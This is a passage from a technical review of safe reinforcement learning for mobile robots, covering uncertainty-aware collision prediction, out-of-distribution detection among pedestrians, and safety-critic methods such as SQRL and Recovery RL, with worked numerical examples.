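The ensemble was clearly better than the single network, particularly when the car was meant to drive itself most of the time. At 50% autonomy, dropout alone did worse than using no uncertainty estimate. The method in the last row first uses a second model to redraw the new image as several similar images of the kind found in training, so that uncertainty about what the image contains adds to the spread. This helped a little at 50% autonomy but not at 90%, where even the ensembles missed about a third of the crashes.

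The warning may also come too late. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained five agents on a video game in which a badly timed jump ends in lava a few steps later. After the agents had trained on ten levels, the spread among their value estimates helped predict a fatal fall one step ahead in new levels, but it helped less over a window of ten steps. A fast-moving robot needs the longer warning, since one step may not be enough time to brake.

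Engineers still use disagreement to control speed, but they add other safeguards. In *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), a simulated drone flies through forests using a predictor with five output branches. As the branches disagree more, the drone slows to as little as half its commanded speed, and beyond a critical level of disagreement it brakes and hovers. Lee warns that disagreement can stay low in an unfamiliar scene if the image encoder, the network that compresses the camera image, gives that scene nearly the same code as a familiar one. The drone therefore also limits its speed according to the free distance that its depth camera measures.

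With only these safeguards, Lee's most successful policy crashed in 72.2% of 180 missions. Adding a shield with no learned parts, which keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and corrects commands that lead towards them, cut the crash rate to 22.2% but raised the share of missions that ran out of time from 2.8% to 23.3%. The policy was weak, since it had largely learned to repeat its last command. The crashes are therefore little evidence of the ensemble's quality, but they suggest that slowing down when unsure cannot make a poor policy safe.

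### When slowing down helps

Slowing down to make crashes gentler is worth the lost time only if a faster crash would cause costly damage. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation*, later stopped using uncertainty estimates and let a similar car learn at a fixed 1.2 m/s. It backed up on its own after each collision, and a person had to step in only when it flipped over, about every 30 minutes. After four hours of data, it drove 52.4 metres on average before crashing, compared with 3.4 metres for random steering. Unlike a large drone, the car was small and sturdy enough to hit walls repeatedly.

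Uncertainty is also a poor reason to slow down where there is nothing to hit. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) use a full-size off-road vehicle with a model that predicts a range of places where each plan might take it. The planner penalises a plan if some of those places contain an obstacle, so the same uncertainty slows the vehicle between trees but not in a field. On one run it covered 3.3 km in under nine minutes. On another it slid sideways through mud at about 5 m/s and kept its throttle high because it was clear of obstacles.

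Gibson and colleagues found that hand-written speed limits near hazards were too cautious and that a direct penalty on uncertainty was hard to tune. The cautious estimate in Kahn and colleagues' formula is more specific than such a penalty, because it measures uncertainty about collisions rather than about the vehicle's position. It would still slow a robot in a large empty hall that looks unlike the robot's training data. Gibson and colleagues' model, however, covers only outcome uncertainty, so it offers no special protection against an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

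All three of Kahn and colleagues' tests used stationary obstacles, and the two drones each faced only one. Slowing down near a pillar always makes a crash gentler and gives the robot more time to turn, but a pedestrian can walk into a robot that has nearly stopped in the wrong place. Lütjens and colleagues instead have their agent choose a path that is certain to be safe when it is near unfamiliar obstacles.

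## Recognising unfamiliar situations among pedestrians

Slowing down in response to uncertainty can be dangerous, since a car that stops on a highway risks being hit from behind. Lütjens and colleagues therefore kept Kahn and colleagues' idea of penalising model uncertainty but removed its link to speed. Their robot steers to stay further away from any pedestrian whose movements its networks cannot predict reliably.

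### Predictions from a short history

A pedestrian's position and velocity at a single moment do not show whether that person is about to turn or has begun to make way. The collision predictor is therefore an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. It takes the pedestrian's recent positions and velocities, the robot's recent actions and one motion that the robot could make next, and outputs the probability that this motion leads to a collision. A pedestrian who has just come into view has little history, so the program masks the missing steps to let the network still make a prediction.

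The robot plans with MPC, choosing among 11 motions with different headings by their cost:

cost = 25 × mean + w × variance + 2 × time to goal

For each motion, the ensemble and dropout together produce a hundred collision probabilities, from which the mean and variance are calculated. The time to goal is calculated for a straight line from the end of the motion to the goal.

Pedestrians react to the robot, so the training data must come from the robot's own driving. Data from another driver would show only how pedestrians respond to that driver. Retraining happens after each batch of episodes, as in Kahn and colleagues' method.

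### From seeking uncertainty to avoiding it

A robot that avoids uncertainty from the start may never try the actions it needs to learn about. Kahn and colleagues suspected this problem in their Bebop drone. To avoid it, Lütjens and colleagues start the variance weight w at −50,000 and raise it steadily to 200. While w is negative, uncertainty lowers the cost of a motion, so the robot prefers motions for which the networks' predictions differ.

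Suppose that a robot can drive straight past an unfamiliar pedestrian or take a detour:

| Motion | Mean | Variance | Time to goal | Cost, w = −50,000 | Cost, w = 0 | Cost, w = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight on | 0.10 | 0.040 | 8 s | **−1,981.5** | **18.5** | 26.5 |
| Detour | 0.08 | 0.005 | 10 s | −228 | 22 | **23** |

Early in training, when w is negative, the robot drives straight on because the networks disagree about that motion. At w = 0 it drives straight on because that route is quicker, and at w = 200 it takes the detour. If w rises steadily from −50,000 to 200, it is negative for 99.6% of the rise. The robot therefore seeks uncertainty for nearly the whole rise, which would be dangerous outside a simulator, although the effect weakens as the networks come to agree.

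A test with a stationary obstacle between the robot and its goal shows why exploration matters. Untrained networks give meaningless collision estimates, so the time-to-goal term drives the robot into the obstacle. When the obstacle was close to the start and w was constant, the robot never learned to go around it reliably, and 80% of runs ended in a collision. With a rising w, the collision rate, averaged over five training sessions, settled at a lower level. When the obstacle was further away, the robot learned to avoid nearly all collisions whether w was constant or rising.

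### Noisy and missing observations

For the main tests, the robot trained with one moving obstacle that followed a cooperative rule, under which both parties help to avoid a collision. Lütjens and colleagues then disturbed the robot's observations in four new ways: adding random noise with a standard deviation of half a metre for position and half a metre per second for velocity, dropping 20% of observations, hiding the obstacle's velocity, or hiding its position.

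They measured uncertainty as the sum of the variances for all 11 motions. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is greatest when half are 0 and half are 1, which gives 0.25, so the sum cannot exceed about 2.75. The baseline for collisions was a robot with w set to zero:

| Condition | Summed variance | Share of ceiling | Collisions compared with baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar data | 0.363 | 13% | similar |
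| Added noise | 0.820 | 30% | fewer |
| Hidden velocity | 1.37 | 50% | fewer |
| Dropped observations | 1.93 | 70% | similar |
| Hidden position | 2.41 | 88% | fewer |

Uncertainty rose clearly in all four disturbed conditions, but this did not always prevent collisions. Dropped observations produced the second-highest uncertainty and no fewer collisions, although the baseline took longer to reach its goal. Detecting an unfamiliar situation helps only if some of the available motions are recognisably safer than others.

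The baseline in this comparison trained with w = 0 throughout, so it lacked both the early exploration and the later caution. Some of its extra collisions may therefore be due to its narrower training experience. A cleaner test would train both robots on the same schedule, then set w to zero for one of them.

### Pedestrians who do not make way

All four disturbances affected what the robot observed. Lütjens and colleagues were motivated by a different situation, in which a robot that has learned among cooperative pedestrians meets one who does not cooperate. When they tested this, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. This is the most important result in the paper, because the danger is realistic and the method gave no useful warning of it.

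They suggest two explanations. The first is that uncooperative pedestrians were not new to the networks. Cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while they are still far from the robot, so the networks had been trained on plenty of straight walking. The uncooperative pedestrians differed in that they kept walking straight at close range, when a robot has little time to react. The second is that dropout, which is known to be overconfident, may have missed a novelty that a better estimate would have detected.

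The way Lütjens and colleagues measured uncertainty suggests a third possibility, which they do not discuss. They took the variance of the probabilities, whereas Kahn and colleagues measured the spread of the raw scores. If the mean probability is m, this variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). A mean of 1% therefore limits the variance to 0.0099 and the penalty, at w = 200, to 1.98, which is about the same as the penalty for one second's delay. A robot that has met only pedestrians who make way has good reason to predict almost no danger, so even strong disagreement among its networks would add only a small penalty.

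### Dropout compared with ensembles

If dropout were the main problem, a different estimator should do better. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) compared MC-dropout with an ensemble of 20 networks. It measured uncertainty about the robot's own action instead of the probability of collision. Each network outputs an average heading and speed, and a variance for each. The spread of the averages across 20 predictions measures model uncertainty, and the mean of the variances measures outcome uncertainty.

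The robot trained in simulation with a single pedestrian who swapped places with it. In the tests, when its uncertainty passed a threshold near a pedestrian, it switched to a standard collision-avoidance rule that treated people as 1.5 times their real size. The table gives the share of collisions that this switch prevented:

| Disturbance | MC-dropout | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in observations | 100% | 79% |
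| Noise in the robot's actions | 6% | 0% |
| Faster pedestrians | 56% | 16% |
| More pedestrians | 81% | 59% |

MC-dropout did better than the ensemble under every disturbance, whereas the ensemble did better in McAllister and colleagues' test with the car. One reason may be that Flögel and colleagues switched off 10% of units during training but 50% during testing, and they found that a suitable dropout rate was crucial. Neither method helped much with noise in the actions, probably because the noise also distorted the cautious commands.

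These figures are weaker evidence about unforeseen disturbances, because Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after studying how uncertainty responded to the kinds of disturbance tested. They acknowledge that needing this analysis is a drawback. The percentages also do not include how often the robot switched unnecessarily.

Changes in pedestrians' speed were hard to detect. The ensemble's model uncertainty about heading did not measurably increase when pedestrians walked up to eight times faster. With dropout, this uncertainty rose, but only about an eighth as strongly as with noisy observations. This comparison is rough because the two disturbances have different scales. Flögel and colleagues also tried a learned collision predictor inspired by the work of Lütjens's group, but it performed well only for noise in the actions, so they used the thresholds instead.

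The choice of estimator hardly mattered in a different task, recognising human activities from sensor data. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) let a robot act only when the recognition network was confident enough. On one dataset, they compared MC-dropout, a three-network ensemble and simple scores computed from one network's output probabilities. When thresholds were set so that the robot acted equally often, the methods made the same decision in at least about 98% of cases. Changing the threshold had a much larger effect than changing the method.

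### Uncertain is not the same as unfamiliar

Newer tests support the explanation that uncooperative pedestrians did not look new to the networks. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes states that an agent has rarely visited from familiar states in which actions now have different consequences. The paper tests detectors on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Its measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores an unfamiliar case higher than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

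A detector based on MC-dropout scored between 0.755 and 0.877 on rarely visited states, but only between 0.376 and 0.669 when gravity, mass or another physical parameter had changed. Prashant and colleagues built a detector that learns which state normally follows which and flags a next state that does not fit. It scored between 0.696 and 0.860 on the same changes. An uncooperative pedestrian resembles a change of this kind, because each position is ordinary and only the response to the robot is new. An LSTM reads a history, so its input includes that response, but it is trained to predict collisions accurately, and nothing in that training forces the networks to disagree about an unusual response.

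Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more generally that uncertainty about an input's label does not show whether the input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs can be uncertain about which of the two an image shows, but it need not learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane. It may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane happens to share the relevant features. They argue that ensembles do not solve this, because model uncertainty is still uncertainty about the label. As training data accumulate, the plausible models converge and disagree less, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. In their demonstration, more training data made an uncertainty-based detector worse at recognising new classes.

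That demonstration modelled uncertainty only in the weights of a network's last layer, which a large dataset can determine almost completely. Separately trained deep networks may continue to disagree more on inputs far from the training data. But the basic objection still applies to a collision predictor, because it learns to distinguish collisions from safe passages and does not learn what a normal pedestrian looks like.

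Gaus and colleagues found the same weakness in activity recognition. They withheld a random fifth of the activities from training and tested whether the network was more uncertain when these appeared. The AUC was 0.35, 0.49 and 0.42 on three datasets, at or below chance. On the first dataset, the network's average confidence was higher for the withheld activities (0.74) than for those it was trained on (0.66). When the withheld activities were the rarest ones, the AUC on that dataset rose to 0.67. These tests used simple confidence scores, so they do not show directly how an ensemble would have performed.

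Research on recognising unfamiliar situations in traffic and crowds is still at an early stage. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes novelty detection for motion prediction as relatively underexplored.

### Measuring how wrong the predictions were

A robot can also compare its predictions with what pedestrians actually do. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, predict each pedestrian's path and draw a circle of uncertainty around each predicted position. If the pedestrian ends up outside the circle, its radius grows, and otherwise it shrinks slightly:

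new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the pedestrian was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses that the designer accepts, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 10 cm, a miss increases the radius by 9 cm and a correct prediction reduces it by 1 cm, so the radius settles where about one prediction in ten misses. The full method runs several such estimators with different step sizes and favours those that have recently worked best. The robot receives the radii as input, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps its intrusions into the circles near a set budget.

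Yao and colleagues trained and tested the robot in a simulated crowd of 20 people. Then they changed the crowd, either by letting a fifth of the pedestrians walk at up to twice the normal maximum speed or by having people walk in tight groups:

| Robot | Collisions, familiar crowd | With rushing pedestrians | With groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty estimate | 7.3% | 25.8% | 28.9% |
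| Estimate as input only | 5.9% | 23.0% | 16.9% |
| Estimate as input and safety budget | 2.9% | 12.8% | 5.7% |

Giving the robot an uncertainty estimate without a budget hardly helped against rushing pedestrians. Giving it both halved the collisions, but the table doesn't include a robot with only a budget, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the estimate. The safest robot was also slower, averaging 17.5 seconds per successful trip in the familiar crowd, compared with 12.9 for the robot without an estimate. Another limitation is that an error-based estimate can grow only after a prediction has failed.

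Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, have since tested this method in the situation that Lütjens's group could not handle. They trained it in crowds where everyone made way for the robot. It collided in 0.8% of episodes in those crowds but in 40.5% when nobody made way, because the policy relies on pedestrians to open a gap. Pedestrians who ignore the robot may still be easy to predict, in which case the circles stay small.

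Training with pedestrians who never make way cut collisions to 2.8% in uncooperative crowds and to zero in cooperative ones. It also made the robot unnecessarily cautious. In cooperative crowds, its average path was 16.2 metres long, compared with 10.7 metres for the robot trained in such crowds. Santjoko and colleagues point out that larger safety margins cannot remove this caution, because a prediction can also fail when a pedestrian steps aside and makes the route safer.

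Santjoko and colleagues' method estimates from each pedestrian's recent movements whether that person is reacting to the robot. It then makes a cautious policy more direct when the people nearby are making way. The collision rate was 4.5% in uncooperative crowds, and the average path was 11.0 metres in cooperative ones. The estimates were correct about 85% of the time in simulation. In trials with a physical robot, the researchers supplied the correct labels, so the estimator has not yet guided a real robot. They also trained it on simulated pedestrians they had labelled as reacting or not reacting, which prepares it for a difference they anticipated but not for behaviour outside those two categories.

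## Learning a safety critic before the task: SQRL

A robot can also learn in simulation which actions lead to failure before it starts on a task where failure would be damaging. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method based on this idea, called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The agent first practises an easier task and trains a safety critic on its failures. It then learns a harder task while the critic blocks actions that seem too risky. The designer only has to supply a failure signal I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped something and 0 otherwise.

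### What the safety critic estimates

The safety critic Q_safe(s, a) estimates the discounted probability that the agent will fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Its Bellman equation is

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × (average of Q_safe(s′, a′))

If the state is already a failure, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Otherwise the value is γ times the average value at the next step. This is Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function with a discount factor, γ, added. Srinivasan and colleagues set γ to 0.7 by default, far below the 0.99 that is common for rewards.

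A simple example has three states: a corridor, the doorway at its end, and a collision with the door frame. As before, the robot hits the frame in 20% of fast passages and 1% of slow ones. A successful passage ends the episode and has a value of 0.

| State and action | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | I(s) = 1 | 1 |
| Doorway, fast | 0.7 × 0.20 × 1 | 0.14 |
| Doorway, slow | 0.7 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.007 |
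| Corridor, roll forward, then fast | 0.7 × 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Corridor, roll forward, then slow | 0.7 × 0.007 | 0.0049 |

The last two rows have the same action, rolling forward, but its value is twenty times higher if the policy drives fast afterward.

A network learns these values from recorded steps. For each step, the training program uses a slowly updated copy of the network to calculate the right-hand side of the equation, which serves as the target. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target. Using the copy keeps the targets from shifting with every update.

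A classifier over a fixed horizon, such as Kahn and colleagues' collision predictor, instead estimates the probability of a failure within the next H steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a recent example, labels each state by whether the robot stayed safe for the next H steps and gives later violations less weight. Without that weighting, a classifier with H = 6 should output 1 for a certain collision five steps ahead and 0 for one seven steps ahead. The safety critic has no such cut-off and outputs 0.17 and 0.08 for these two cases.

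The classifier learns from observed outcomes, whereas the critic learns from single steps and its own estimates. This lets information about a failure spread back through many separate episodes, but errors in the critic's estimates can spread the same way.

### Practising where failure is cheap

Pre-training is done where failure is tolerable. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a simulator, a slow-moving robot, a setting with a person present, or records of past accidents; all their own experiments used simulators. The agent learns the easier task with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards the policy for varied actions as well as for high return. Variety matters because the critic can learn only about dangers the agent has encountered.

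The program alternates between training the policy and training the critic. The policy learns the task for a number of steps without any filter. Then the agent runs a few episodes with the filter on, and the critic trains on those. In these episodes the agent prefers actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because their outcomes show most clearly whether the boundary between safe and unsafe is in the right place.

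The designer also chooses the discount factor and the risk threshold ε during pre-training, because testing bad settings on the real task would cause the failures the method is meant to prevent. The default threshold is 0.1.

In the second phase, called fine-tuning, the agent starts from the pre-trained policy and learns the new task. The reward or the physics may differ, but the states, the actions and the definition of failure stay the same. The critic now filters every action. The published algorithm updates the policy but not the critic during this phase.

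### Filtering by sampling

In each state, the agent samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds ε. It picks one of the rest, favouring those more likely under the policy. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk.

Suppose that the robot samples four speeds and the threshold is 0.1:

| Sampled speed | Estimated risk, wide doorway | Estimated risk, narrow doorway |
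| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.02 | 0.15 |

At the wide doorway, the agent chooses between 0.5 and 0.3 m/s. At the narrow one, every sampled speed has an estimated risk above the limit, so it falls back to 0.3 m/s. Stopping might have been safe, but the agent had not sampled that action and so could not choose it. In the experiments, the fallback actions typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much more reward in that episode.

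With a filter alone, the policy could go on proposing actions that the filter rejects. Fine-tuning therefore adds a term to the policy's objective:

ν × (ε − Q_safe(s, proposed action))

Here ν is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the critic's average value for the proposed actions exceeds the threshold ε. With ν = 5 and ε = 0.1, proposing to drive fast through the doorway contributes 5 × (0.1 − 0.14) = −0.2, and proposing to drive slowly contributes 5 × (0.1 − 0.007) = 0.465. The policy gradually shifts towards driving slowly. *Learning to be Safe* applies this term to the action that the policy proposes before filtering. Nearly all executed actions have already passed the filter, so applying the term to them would give the policy little correction.

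The multiplier again needs careful tuning. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) ran SQRL on six of their own simulated tasks and found that its performance depended strongly on the multiplier's starting value. They settled on values ranging from 10 to 5,000.

### Why the critic learns from the filtered policy

Training the critic on everything recorded during pre-training gives it valuable data about failures, but those records also include actions from early, nearly random versions of the policy. If the critic learns from recorded sequences, a′ in the Bellman equation is whatever the agent did next, so a careful action looks dangerous if a reckless one followed it.

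The doorway shows the effect. If half of the recorded passages were fast and half slow, the value of rolling forward along the corridor is

0.7 × (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.007) = 0.051

With a threshold of 0.05, the filter would not let the robot roll forward at all, even though it would also stop the robot from driving fast at the doorway. If the critic instead learns from episodes with the filter on, in which the robot always passes slowly, the value is 0.0049 and the robot can proceed.

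This makes the method circular, because the filter and the critic depend on each other. Srinivasan and colleagues report that early in training the critic was too pessimistic and rejected most safe actions. In an appendix, they describe a compromise. The filtered policy generates the episodes, which go into a small buffer of recent data, but the next action a′ in the training target comes from the unfiltered policy.

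This detail, though given in an appendix, is important because the choice of a′ determines which policy the critic evaluates. In the experiments, the critic estimates the risk of taking one action and then continuing without a filter. It overstates the risk where the unfiltered policy is riskier than the filtered one. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the circular definition and the corrections it requires among the method's limitations.

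### Falls and drops in simulation

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal on a flat map. A narrow bridge between two pits of lava led straight to the goal, and a longer route went around the pits. In the second, Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to move at 0.4 m/s. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand practised rotating a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it 50% further.

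| Task | Failure | Failures with SQRL while learning the new task | Task performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lava bridge | falling into the lava | about 1% | high for all methods |
| Minitaur | falling over | about 5%, against about three times as many for SAC | robot learned to walk faster |
| Cube rotation | dropping the cube | fewest of all methods | lower than SAC |

The SAC baseline uses the same learning algorithm without a safety critic, and it had the same pre-training and fine-tuning tasks, so extra practice is unlikely to explain the difference in falls. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained four earlier safe-learning methods in both phases, including Achiam and colleagues' constrained algorithm and a version of Geibel and Wysotzki's. On the lava bridge, all the methods learned a good policy, but only SQRL was safe while it learned.

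Safety also helped the agent learn. A fall ends the episode, so the unfiltered agent's reward dropped sharply whenever it tried new behaviour that turned out to be unsafe. SQRL mostly explored among safe actions and improved more steadily. The exception was cube rotation, where the filter was overly cautious, so the hand dropped the cube less often but was worse at turning it.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the threshold ε by doubling the noise on the lava map and comparing two values. The agent took the long way round at 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2. It behaved consistently over repeated trials, so the threshold controls how much risk the agent accepts. But the comparison shows only the agent's routes, not how often it fell, so it is not evidence that a threshold of 0.05 keeps falls below 5%.

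The failures in these experiments were all falls and drops in simulation. The results show that a critic can transfer from one task to a similar one, including a variant in which Minitaur's feet had 25% more friction. They are weak evidence about cars on a road or drones among trees, where the danger comes from obstacles that the robot has to perceive and that may move. Some of Thananjeyan and colleagues' simulated tasks are closer to collision avoidance, because failure means hitting a wall or an obstacle. Their own method balanced successes and collisions better than SQRL on those tasks.

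### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below ε. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis but not for the experiments:

- The critic is perfect for every state and action that the agent experiences.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that the agent meets in the new task.
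- An action that can cause a failure on the next step does so with a probability above ε.
- In every state that is not itself a failure, some action leads to another such state.

The safety guarantee depends mostly on a perfect critic and full coverage, and a real robot has neither. A new task is useful because it takes the robot into new situations. A Minitaur that learns to walk faster will reach combinations of speed and posture that were rare during its earlier training, and a change in friction can make a previously correct estimate wrong. Like Geibel and Wysotzki's estimate, the critic does not measure model uncertainty. Srinivasan and colleagues leave unfamiliar inputs to future work.

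The doorway example violates the assumption about immediate danger, because a slow passage fails 1% of the time. Even where the assumption holds, the filter can let a dangerous action through. For ε = 0.1, an action with a 12% chance of immediate failure satisfies the assumption, but its value can be as low as 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, which is low enough to pass the filter.

The last assumption rules out situations where failure is already unavoidable. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a kerb. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent the collision. A filter that finds no acceptable action in such a situation can only choose the least bad one.

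Even if all four assumptions hold, the theorem limits a discounted probability, which can be much smaller than the real one. Take a walking robot with a 1% chance of falling at every step. Its critic value q satisfies

q = 0.7 × (0.01 + 0.99 × q)

which gives q = 0.023. This passes a threshold of 0.05 easily. Yet over 500 steps, the length of a Minitaur episode, the robot falls with a probability of 99.3%. Minitaur's actual rate of about 5% is much better than the theorem requires, so the credit belongs to the training and not to the guarantee.

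### What the discount hides

A failure that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of 0.7^10 = 0.028, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 accepts the action that leads to it. The value first exceeds the threshold when the failure is eight steps away, which may be too late to brake.

| Steps until a certain failure | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
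| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the episode ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.7, such an episode lasts 3.3 steps on average, so SQRL's critic estimates a probability of failure, but mostly for the next few steps. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets discounting in the same way for the opposite event, a safe arrival.

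For a fixed policy, the discounted value is zero exactly where the undiscounted value is zero. With a perfect critic, a threshold of zero would therefore reject every action that risks failure, however far in the future. In practice, a network rarely outputs exactly zero, and if every action carries some risk, this threshold would leave the robot with no allowed actions.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tested SQRL's learning rule on two simple control problems whose truly safe states are known. In one, a particle has to stay between two limits on a line. The critic recognised most of the safe states, but only with a well-chosen threshold, even though the threshold should in theory have been zero. In the other, a simplified car moving at constant speed has to steer into a circle, and the critic did poorly. A discount factor of 0.9 worked better than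 0.7.

Without the discount, nothing corrects a wrong starting estimate, which is the same problem Geibel and Wysotzki's equation has with a robot that stands still forever. With γ = 0.7, repeated updates shrink such an estimate to almost zero. Fontanari and colleagues trained an undiscounted version of SQRL's critic for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. It classified every state they tested as unsafe, including the 23.6% that were safe. They attribute this to failures being the only outcomes with a fixed label, which left the network with no training signal for success. Undiscounted critics need some other evidence of safety, such as reaching a goal.

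Raising the discount factor while keeping it below 1 causes a milder version of this problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates on maps of their navigation tasks. With a higher γ, the estimated risk rose earlier on the way to a wall, which gives the robot more warning. If γ was too high, the risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart. They chose values from 0.5 to 0.85, depending on the task. For one maze they used γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, so a certain collision three steps ahead has a value of 0.125, which is below the threshold, and the action is allowed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a higher discount factor of 0.99 for their safety critic.

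Sue and colleagues keep the discount but cancel its effect on the penalty for failing. The penalty at step t is 1 / (γ^t × (1 − γ)), so its discounted value at the start of the episode is always 1 / (1 − γ). The robot also earns a small reward, at most 1, for each step in a safe position. These rewards can never add up to the penalty, so in theory a threshold of zero separates doomed states, which have negative values, from safe ones, which have positive values. The learned values did not fit the theory as neatly, and for a simulated car that had to steer around a forbidden zone, Sue and colleagues found a threshold of 67.38 by trying different settings. With that threshold, the car completed every test episode safely.

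## Handing over to a second policy near danger: Recovery RL

SQRL trains one policy both to earn reward and to avoid danger. Recovery RL splits these jobs between two policies. A task policy learns only from reward, a recovery policy learns only to lower the estimated risk, and a safety critic determines at each step which one controls the robot.

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a single policy can do badly at both learning a task and staying safe because the two goals conflict. The policy has to try many different actions to learn the task, but staying safe rules out many of them. If the training objective is reward minus a penalty for risk, every update is a compromise between the two goals, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps changing the weight of the penalty during training.

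A single policy also limits a filter to the actions that policy samples. SQRL's robot could not stop at the narrow doorway because its policy had not sampled stopping. A recovery policy can choose to stop even if the task policy would never propose stopping.

### One step with two policies

Suppose that the robot is at the doorway and the risk threshold is 0.1. One training step goes as follows:

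1. The task policy proposes an action, here driving fast.
2. The safety critic, trained with the same equation as SQRL's, estimates the risk of that action as 0.14.
3. Because 0.14 is above the threshold, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead, here backing away into the corridor. With an estimate of 0.1 or less, it would have driven fast.
4. The program stores the step twice. The record for the task policy contains the proposed action and the reward. The record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the action that the robot actually took and whether it failed.
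5. The program updates both policies and the critic from the stored records.

The critic estimates the risk for the whole system, assuming that the recovery policy will take over again when necessary. An action therefore counts as dangerous only if recovery might fail afterwards, so a robot with a good recovery policy can go closer to obstacles.

### Relabelling the actions

Recovery RL deliberately records the action the task policy proposed, even when the robot did something else. If the task policy proposed driving fast but the recovery policy made the robot back away, the task policy's training data lists driving fast as the action. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling, and without it their robot rarely completed the task they tested.

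In the doorway example, suppose that the reward critic values driving fast at 8 and driving slowly at 5.94, and that backing away earns nothing. Without relabelling, the new record corrects the value of backing away but leaves the value of driving fast at 8. So each time the robot returns to the doorway, the task policy proposes driving fast and the recovery policy backs the robot away.

With relabelling, driving fast is recorded as earning nothing and leading to the corridor. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the new target for driving fast is 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. A step size of 0.1 lowers the value of driving fast from 8 to 7.85. The corridor then loses value too, and after 16 such attempts the value of driving fast is below 5.94, the value of driving slowly. The task policy now proposes driving slowly, which the critic allows.

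The relabelled record is accurate if the critic and the recovery policy count as part of the environment, because proposing to drive fast then makes the robot back away. But this environment changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy learns, so older records can become misleading. The critic's records must keep the action the robot actually took, or the critic would learn that driving fast is as safe as backing away.

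Relabelling does not always teach the task policy to be safe. If the recovery policy drove slowly through the doorway instead of backing away, proposing "fast" would earn the same 5.94 as proposing "slow", so training would not teach the task policy to prefer "slow". The robot may therefore still need its critic and recovery policy after training.

The technique suits off-policy learning, but Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, point out that it biases on-policy updates, which assume that the current policy chose every recorded action. They built an on-policy version of Recovery RL that switched policies whenever a simulated robot left a hand-set safe region. Average falls dropped from 17,458 without recovery to 1,753 with it on Go1, a four-legged robot, but rose from 37,600 to 51,987 on another, called Ant. Ant's recovery policy was less reliable, succeeding in 70%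 to 91% of replayed attempts, compared with at least 97% for Go1's.

The proposed method leaves recovery steps out of the reward-based policy update and imitates recovery actions only when the recovery succeeded. It reduced falls in the Ant task to 866. Without this selective imitation, at most 2 of 10 runs reached the target reward, so correcting the bias was not enough by itself.

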